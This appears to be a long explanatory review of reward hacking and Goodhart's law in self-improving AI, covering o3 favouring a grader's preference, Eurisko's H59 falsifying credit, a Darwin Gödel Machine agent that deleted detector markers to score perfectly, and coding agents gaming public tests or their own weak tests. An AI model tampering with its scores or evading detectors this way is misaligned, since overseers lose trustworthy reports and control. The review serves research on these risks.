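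The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred explicit loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies received the same coding tasks. If the first copy uses the compact style more often than the second, the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described these preferences but never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

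The design needs two parties in conflict because a model that learns one party's preference tends to assume the others share it. The researchers also had a reason not to state the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

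They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest and then found that it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
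|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early version when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so a test with an honest grader would have made it look better. Its tendency to side with the grader on matters of style also grew during training, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, while its behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

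The evidence from o3 is limited because the trend varied from one set of tasks to another and nearly all the tasks involved coding. The researchers also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

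The o3 result counts against the view that training won't affect thoughts about reward, but it doesn't show that the model would tamper with its reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the promise test, the model completed its task to satisfy the grader and had no opportunity to take over the grading.

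### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework to explain why traits become more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* similarly describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

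An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training on a task doubles the odds of every strategy that works on it. A habit such as "sort the list first" works on only one task, but the reward-seeking strategy "work out what the grader checks" works on all of them. Reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times less likely than each habit, and training lasts 20 rounds.

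| Number of tasks | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for reward-seeking | Final odds of reward-seeking against a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About even |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 524 to 1 |

Turner noted in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task and each specialised skill on only a few, although he expected the skills to dominate. Both sides therefore agree that training strengthens whatever led to reward, but they disagree about how often thoughts about reward occur early in training and how much they help. The arithmetic assumes that reward-seeking works as well as the specialised skill on every task. If working out what the grader wants takes time or leads to mistakes, the skills keep more of their advantage.

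SSA favours general strategies for a similar reason. In the 1997 maze, for example, it removed the habit that suited only goal 5. But if a single counter records the reward for every task, tampering with that counter increases the recorded reward on all of them, so the tampering would survive a change of task that eliminated more specialised habits.

Planning and selection combine when a language model proposes changes to its own code and those changes are kept or discarded according to a score. A model that doesn't seek reward will propose tampering only by accident, though selection will favour those accidents, while a model that does seek reward may propose it on purpose. This difference matters once the owner closes a loophole, because a system that found the loophole by chance has to wait for another accident, whereas a reward-seeking model can work out what the new evaluator rewards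 and look for a way around it.

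## How far can a measured score and real performance drift apart?

A lucky afternoon and a forged parcel count both raise the delivery robot's reward rate without any improvement in its work. The two errors cause very different losses once a system keeps selecting whatever scores highest. Researchers have calculated how large the loss can become in several idealised cases, but a system that rewrites itself breaks some of the assumptions behind those results.

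### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relation between a proxy and a goal.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example for the robot's reward rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | The robot keeps a new route because many orders happened to come in that week |
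| Extremal | The relation changes at scores nobody has seen before | Above 30 parcels an hour, the robot can gain speed only by throwing them |
| Causal | An action changes the measure without changing the goal | The robot edits the file that holds its count |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the measure | A shop orders empty boxes so that the robot keeps favouring its street |

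Regressional failure affects every inexact measure, so Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest kind to correct, because a designer who knows how noisy a score is can discount high scores to match. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

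The same act can count as a causal or an adversarial failure. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes pupils' test scores. The failure is causal if the teacher relies on the scores, but adversarial if a school authority does. When the robot edits its count, the policy changes the number and SSA relies on it, so the label depends on whether one treats SSA and the policy as a single system.

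Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did not expect adversarial failure in their experiments, because their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. That warning seems to apply now, given the programs that hid work from a timer.

### Luck in the winning score

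Suppose the robot tests rewrites of its policy. Their true effects on the reward rate follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point an hour. Each measurement adds an independent error with the same distribution. True effect and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so a rewrite that measures 2 points an hour better is, on average, only 1 point an hour better.

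More generally, let *s* be the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* that of the errors. The share of a measured lead that is real is, on average,

*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

If the robot tests *n* rewrites and keeps the best, the winner's expected score is √(*s*² + *e*²) × *κ*ₙ, where *κ*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. With *s* = *e* = 1, this gives:

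| Rewrites tested | *κ*ₙ | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows slowly with every extra rewrite, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of *n* for large *n*. The true gain grows too, so in this case the robot is right to test more rewrites, even though it should expect only half of the gain it measures to be real.

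If the rewrites barely differ (*s* = 0.2) and the errors stay the same, the best of 100 still measures 2.56 points better, but its expected true gain is only 0.10.

The gap between measured score and real performance is even wider if most of an agent's rewrites do harm. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task.

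Hu and Tang also analyse an extreme case in which every rewrite does the same harm and each round uses fresh test questions. A system that accepts any rewrite with a measured gain then gets steadily worse, while its log shows an improvement at every change. Suppose each rewrite lowers the robot's real score by 0.5 points an hour and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. If the robot tests one rewrite per round, it accepts the rewrite 31% of the time, and its real score falls by an average of about 0.15 points an hour each round. Testing more rewrites increases the loss, because error is more likely to make at least one look like an improvement. With 16 rewrites and independent errors, this happens 99.7% of the time, and the average loss rises to about 0.5 points an hour each round.

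A Bayesian correction raises the bar for acceptance. If the average rewrite has a true effect of *μ* and the errors are independent, the robot should accept the best one only if its measured gain exceeds

−*μe*²/*s*².

With *μ* = −0.5 and *e* = 1, a rewrite needs a measured gain above 0.5 points when *s* = 1, but above 12.5 points when *s* = 0.2. Accepting every measured gain is right only if rewrites have zero effect on average. The correction requires knowing the distribution of true effects, which a system with a single life has to guess from a few noisy results. It also may not improve results in practice. Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, calibrated on pilot runs, and it did not beat the simple rule over whole runs.

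Their formula for the winner's overstatement stops applying when a system reuses its test questions. A version that won by luck on those questions keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". It may block some harmful rewrites, and perhaps some good ones too. SSA can have the same effect after an early lucky streak.

SSA keeps measuring the changes it retains, so luck tends to average out, but only if the measurement errors are independent of the rewrite being judged. A rewrite that alters the counter breaks that assumption, and measuring longer with the altered counter will not reveal the error.

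### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation with normal errors also assumes that huge errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also model the score as the goal plus a discrepancy, but they vary how common extreme discrepancies are. With normal discrepancies, they find only a very weak version of Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme merit, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Once a search reaches those scores, continuing to raise the score tends to make the goal worse.

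One common safeguard penalises a system for departing from its original policy. Developers use it when they train language models on human ratings, on the theory that the ratings are most reliable for familiar behaviour. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new probabilities *P* with the old ones *Q*:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

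Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely if the original policy's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a high score falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target score, there is a policy that reaches it on average and whose divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero. This policy behaves like the original almost all the time but very rarely gets an enormous score.

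Suppose the robot's new policy copies the old one, except that it scores above some threshold *t* with probability 10/*t*. Those rare events add at least 10 points to its average score. The divergence depends on how often the old policy exceeded *t*:

| Threshold *t* | How often the new policy exceeds it | Divergence if the old policy did so with probability 1/*t*³ | Divergence if the old policy did so with probability e^(−*t*) |
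|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The policy can shrink its departure almost to zero by producing rarer and larger scores under the power law in the third column, but not under the exponential tail in the last column. If the large scores come from errors, the robot's measured score rises by 10 points while it delivers about as many parcels as before.

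Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. They tested two open reward models, networks that score text as a human rater would, and found mostly light-tailed scores. A search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best result 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. Even if a heavy tail exists, training would not necessarily find a policy that exploits it.

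SSA has no penalty for departing from an earlier policy, so it more closely resembles another process that Kwa and colleagues analyse, which accepts anything that scores above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of whatever passes falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. SSA raises its threshold with every success. The damage is limited only as long as none of the counter's entries are forged.

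Capping the reward restores it, but a cap can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. Once a loss reached the cap, a larger loss would not reduce the program's reward any further.

Even light-tailed errors can be unsafe if they depend on true value. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator measures them exactly unless they lie between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. As the required score rises, nearly everything that passes comes from this noisy middle and so has a true value of at most 1. Kwa and colleagues use a similar case to show why independence matters, and they suspect that real reward models violate it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation that doesn't assume independence. Self-modification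 is another reason to drop the assumption, because a single rewrite can change both how well the robot works and the errors in its counter.

### When nobody can hack a proxy

Some proxies reward the wrong thing however carefully one measures them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can optimise such a proxy without risk. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Write *J*₁ for a policy's value under the true reward and *J*₂ for its value under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are policies *π* and *π*′ with

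*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

Their example is a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic above bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

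This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxies are unhackable if the robot can adjust the probability of every action slightly in any direction. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy earns it, so it is linear in those frequencies. If the values under the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, some step always raises one and lowers the other. A robot with freely adjustable probabilities can take that step. Restricting it to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because small steps in every direction remain possible. Schmidhuber's table of adjustable probabilities comes close to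 meeting the theorem's condition, although his learner changed them in discrete steps.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. On a line, a linear function can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards that rank any pair of policies in opposite orders must rank all the policies in opposite orders. Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the parcel count may not be one.

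The same 2026 paper extends the analysis to agents that plan with a model of the world. Even with a correct reward, an imperfect model can rank two policies in the wrong order, and such errors are practically unavoidable on large policy sets. A finite set of policies guarantees an exception for rewards but not for models. A system that tests its rewrites in simulation therefore risks errors from its model as well as from a bad counter.

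These theorems assume a fixed environment and a fixed list of possible actions. A self-modifying system can add to the list by writing itself a new tool, which may make a previously safe proxy hackable. In the first row of the table, the proxy ignores only the kitchen. Suppose the robot learns to clean the garage, which is also worth 1 point to the owner and nothing under the proxy. The proxy now ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the kitchen and the garage, although the owner would prefer to have both cleaned.

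A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking. A search may never come across that pair.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small simulated environments, paired each true reward with proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, and optimised the proxies with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation intensified.

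Their explanation uses the same geometry, in which each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy scores better the further its point lies in that direction.

Suppose the proxy points 60° away from the true reward. From a starting point inside the solid, the system moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the scales are chosen so that each unit of distance gains 1 point on the proxy, it also gains cos 60° = 0.5 points of true reward. When the system reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn. If it turns another 40° away from the true reward, each unit still gains cos 40° = 0.77 points on the proxy but loses 0.17 points of true reward, because the angle to the true reward is now 100°. The same 60° error in the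 proxy only slowed the system's progress while it had room to improve everything at once, but at the boundary the system has to give up true reward to keep raising its proxy score.

The fall in the proxy's own rate of gain, from 1 to 0.77, is a warning that a designer can observe. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle *θ* of the proxy. If the path makes an angle *φ* with the proxy, it may be as much as *φ* + *θ* away from the true reward, and true reward may fall once this sum exceeds 90°. That is the same as cos *φ* < sin *θ*. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop optimising as soon as

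(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved) < sin *θ* × (length of the proxy's direction vector).

In the example, sin 60° is 0.87. The first stretch passes because its value, 1, is above this threshold, and the second fails because its value, 0.77, is below it. The system therefore stops at the boundary between them, where the true reward is highest.

The inequality holds for any two policies, however far apart, so a designer could in principle apply it to a single rewrite. The more the rewrite changed behaviour, the more reward it would have to gain. SSA, by contrast, accepts any increase in the reward rate, however much the agent's behaviour changes.

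The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it has to prevent a fall in every possible true reward within the angle *θ*, and most of those would have kept rising. If *θ* is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

If a system can tamper with its counter, *θ* may be too large for the rule to be useful. If a delivery earns 1 point and an edit to the counter earns a million, while the owner values only deliveries, the measured reward and the owner's reward point in almost perpendicular directions. The sine of *θ* is then almost 1, and the rule rejects nearly every change, whether or not it involves tampering.

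*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any positive amount of information, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent would improve on present performance. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The result favours limiting optimisation by design, but a self-improving system raises its own capability, so it can start within the safe range and later exceed it.

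### When the set of reachable policies grows

Self-modification can also undermine the tests meant to catch these failures. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a system that learns to predict from examples and can change the family of predictors it chooses from. They prove that the system is guaranteed to learn from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach under its own rule for accepting changes has a finite VC dimension.

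The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples for which a set of classifiers can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A single cut-off on a line can match either answer for one point, and a polynomial of degree *d* can match any pattern for *d* + 1 points. If each self-modification raises the degree by one without limit, the system can eventually fit any finite list of answers, including wrong ones. A coding agent that can keep adding a special case for every visible test is in a similar position.

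This limits what a validation set, a separate sample used to judge changes, can prove. Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new predictors must stay within a set of VC dimension at most *K*, fixed in advance, and the error on the validation set must fall by at least 2*ε* + *τ*. Here *τ* is the real improvement the designer wants to guarantee, and *ε* allows for chance. It is proportional to

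√((*K* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*),

where *n* is the number of validation examples and *δ* is the accepted probability that the validation results mislead. If both conditions hold, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least *τ*, apart from that small probability. The system can even reuse the same validation set indefinitely, provided that nobody chose the set of predictors, the cap or the margins after looking at the validation results.

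If the constant of proportionality is 1, *n* = 10,000 and *δ* = 5%, the measured error has to fall by more than 7 percentage points for *K* = 10, and by 63 points for *K* = 1,000, before the guarantee covers any real improvement. Reducing the 63-point threshold to 1 point would take about 40 million examples. A practical system that improves by a point or two at a time would almost never meet this requirement.

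The theorem covers the worst possible data, though. Large neural networks often generalise much better than such bounds predict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A system without a cap loses the guarantee but may still learn.

The result also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A robot's deliveries are not, because what it does today affects which orders and streets it sees tomorrow. The system must also be unable to change the rule that accepts changes, since a system that can loosen the cap or the margin can approve anything. Schmidhuber's early learners met this last condition, and their limited tables of probabilities also restricted what they could become. An agent that writes code of any length has no such restriction unless someone imposes one.

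## What has happened when programs improved themselves against a score?

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 and developed it at Stanford University. The program could alter both its own rules and the code that scored them. Schmidhuber's learners, which came well over a decade later, could change only their own probabilities. Since 2025, several groups have built coding agents that rewrite themselves to raise a score, and some have measured how much of the gain is real.

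### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Eurisko worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding something new. One was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied its heuristics to subjects such as number theory, circuit design and war games. It stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so it could use heuristics to examine, change and create other heuristics.

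Every heuristic in Eurisko had a worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been to the program (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). This included, for instance, how little computing time the heuristic had wasted and how many interesting analogies had come from it. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher worth, so a high score also gave a heuristic more influence.

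One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched it closely and found that whenever other heuristics discovered a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was reward tampering, because H59 falsified a record that Eurisko used to judge its heuristics.

SSA keeps no list of discoverers, so H59 would have gained nothing from a false entry under SSA, but it could have shared in the success of later changes without one.

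Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the system could not modify. Schmidhuber's fixed procedure for comparing reward rates served the same purpose a decade later. Eurisko also produced a heuristic that rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and began eliminating them, but luckily one of the first it eliminated was itself.

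Eurisko also changed its own code to save time. One of its rules recommended replacing any function with a faster one that could often do the same job. Eurisko was written in Lisp, a programming language with a function called EQUAL that checks whether two structures have the same contents. A faster function, EQ, checks only whether they are the same object in memory, so it gives the wrong answer for two identical copies. Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. Lenat reports that most of these replacements were "downright bugs", although a few were improvements.

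Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the results into new design rules. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

Much of this success came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat saw nothing wrong with this, because he wanted to win the tournament, not advance naval warfare. If he had wanted ideas for real ships, the same design would have been reward hacking.

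The case provides little evidence of how a program pursues its score when no one intervenes. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and Eurisko 40%. H59 is also a single anecdote, and Lenat does not count how many other heuristics gained worth in ways he didn't intend.

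### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs without such daily weeding. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, which has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It repeats the following cycle:

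1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and the share it solves is its score.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

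The agents can change their tools, instructions and ways of working, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. SWE-bench contains problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
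|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the best agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |

On Polyglot, the best agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that had guided the search but only 16.5, about two thirds as much, on the whole benchmark. The starting agent did equally well on both, so the difference probably arose because the search selected agents that got lucky on those 50 tasks or had features that suited them.

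Most of the improvement seems to be ordinary good engineering. For example, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. This would explain why the agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the score on Polyglot, which it had never seen. The agent from the Polyglot run improved much less on SWE-bench, so some of its features were probably specific to Polyglot.

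Keeping lower-scoring agents also helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The system made less progress without the archive, when each new agent had to build on the latest working version. SSA could get past such a drop only if the later improvement came before the next evaluation.

### The missing markers

Another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of tampering. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that when the input to the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command to run tests and then a false report that all of them had passed, without running anything. This was a fault in the language model and did not come from the search for higher scores.

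Zhang and colleagues then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a way to stop the model from inventing tool results. To detect invented results, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and its final score was the average over the three. It could score up to 1 point per task for showing no invented results, and up to 2 if it had also used tools in every call to the model.

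In 150 cycles, the system found two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It removed the markers from the log, against instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the problem remained unsolved.

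The agent's code could not alter the detector, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agent. This failed because the detector relied on a log that the agent's code wrote. The modification recorded tool use in a new format, which a comment in the code described as a switch from text markers to structured records. The change may have been a deliberate trick or a well-meant cleanup that happened to disable the detector, and the score would have been the same either way.

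Judged by score alone, agent 114 would rank above agent 96. No later agent could beat 114's score, since 2.0 was the maximum. The archive kept both agents, so a person who read the code could still find the real improvement. Zhang and colleagues read the code and identified the hack, but a single run on three tasks can't show how often such hacks occur.

### How often the proxy rises alone

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often reward hacking occurred in agents that improve other programs. *SpecBench* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reprints the result and the methods. Like agents that rewrite themselves, these agents made changes, measured a score and built on the versions that scored best, but the programs they changed were not their own.

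The researchers gave each task a public score, which the agent saw and optimised, and a private score, which measured performance in more realistic conditions. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the public score was how much faster a GPU program ran by itself, and the private score was how much faster a neural network trained with that program built in. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation problems from programming contests, the public score covered a few test cases and the private score covered the full hidden set.

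Three language models worked on every task three times in each of five set-ups, for 100 steps each time. The study counts a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking.

These figures include much that few people would call cheating. Suppose an operation takes 2% of a network's training time. Doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which random variation between runs could easily hide. The study would then record a real but small improvement as a hack. On ALE-Bench, hacking mostly means that a solution suits the visible test cases better than the hidden ones, which can happen by luck. The figures are good estimates of how often the proxy misled the search, but poor ones of how often the models exploited a flaw in the test.

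Of the models tested on KernelBench, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often (70.5% of results) but had the largest average gap between public and private improvement, while Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often (84.0%) and had the smallest average gap. The choice between them would depend on whether many small errors or fewer large ones do more harm.

Longer optimisation made matters worse. One figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract describes it as the rate of reward hacking, but the main text describes it as the gap between success on the public task and success on the real one. The researchers suggest that early steps find most of the legitimate improvements, and later steps increasingly select changes that help only the public score. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in some of their simulated environments.

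The researchers also tested whether a model could detect its own hacks. At certain points, they gave it the search history and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, its answer went into the instructions for later steps. The table shows the share of results that counted as hacks.

| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
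| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new record cut hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but raised it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. The results for random reviews are just as hard to interpret, because reviewing 15% of steps helped on KernelBench but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. Reviews also did not change the incentives, because the search still selected whatever had the highest public score.

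The results may differ between the benchmarks because a model can recognise some bad GPU programs by reading them, whereas a contest solution that happens to suit the visible cases may look sound. The study did not test this explanation.

### When agents write their own tests

The agents in the ICLR study could not change the public tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. Each model started with a weak program and some initial tests, and could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. A hidden evaluation measured how well the program played.

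In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's final program for the game Seaquest had a perfect score on the model's own tests but earned no points in the hidden evaluation, where random play earns 68.4.

The count of fifteen makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. Six of these programs lost every point at Pong, for a score of −21.0, but random play scores hardly better, at −20.7. The hidden games also behaved differently from those the models could test on, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. Some programs may have failed because nobody had told the models to expect this.

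Some models found a good program and then made it worse. In one run on the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its program passed nearly all of the model's own tests throughout, so the model had no sign that the score had dropped.

This can happen without any attempt to cheat. A model that misunderstands the game may build the same mistake into both the program and the tests. Guo and colleagues express the problem as a limit on any rule that accepts changes using only the evidence the agent can see. Let *P*₊ be the probability distribution of that evidence when a change is harmless, and *P*₋ its distribution when the change does damage. Suppose the rule accepts a change whenever the evidence falls in some set *E*. Its two error rates are then

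- *α* = 1 − *P*₊(*E*), the chance of rejecting a harmless change
- *β* = *P*₋(*E*), the chance of accepting a damaging one.

Adding them gives *α* + *β* = 1 − (*P*₊(*E*) − *P*₋(*E*)). If the two distributions never differ by more than *d* on any set, then

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − *d*.

With *d* = 0.2, for instance, a rule that accepts only 40% of damaging changes must also reject at least 40% of harmless ones. If the agent's tests pass almost every change, *d* is close to zero and the rule does no better than chance. The limit does not apply to tests that distinguish good changes from bad ones, which an agent can sometimes write.

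Guo and colleagues tried two rules for making the agents' tests more demanding. The first allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and the second required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule produced worse programs than no rule for four of six models. A model could satisfy the first rule by adding strict tests for unimportant situations, and the second by writing a program far worse than the one it already had.

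The researchers' own remedy, SEAL, has a fixed outside program play hidden games with both the old and new versions of the program. If the new version is clearly worse, SEAL restores the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether its change passed. Average scores in the hidden Breakout games rose for all six models, from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, although each average comes from only three runs.

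SEAL uses an outside judge and can also undo changes, and undoing may account for much of the benefit. Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Breakout with four models, giving each set-up the same number of proposed changes.

| Rule for accepting changes | Final hidden score | Points lost since the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests, with undoing | 13.9 | 0.5 |
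| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

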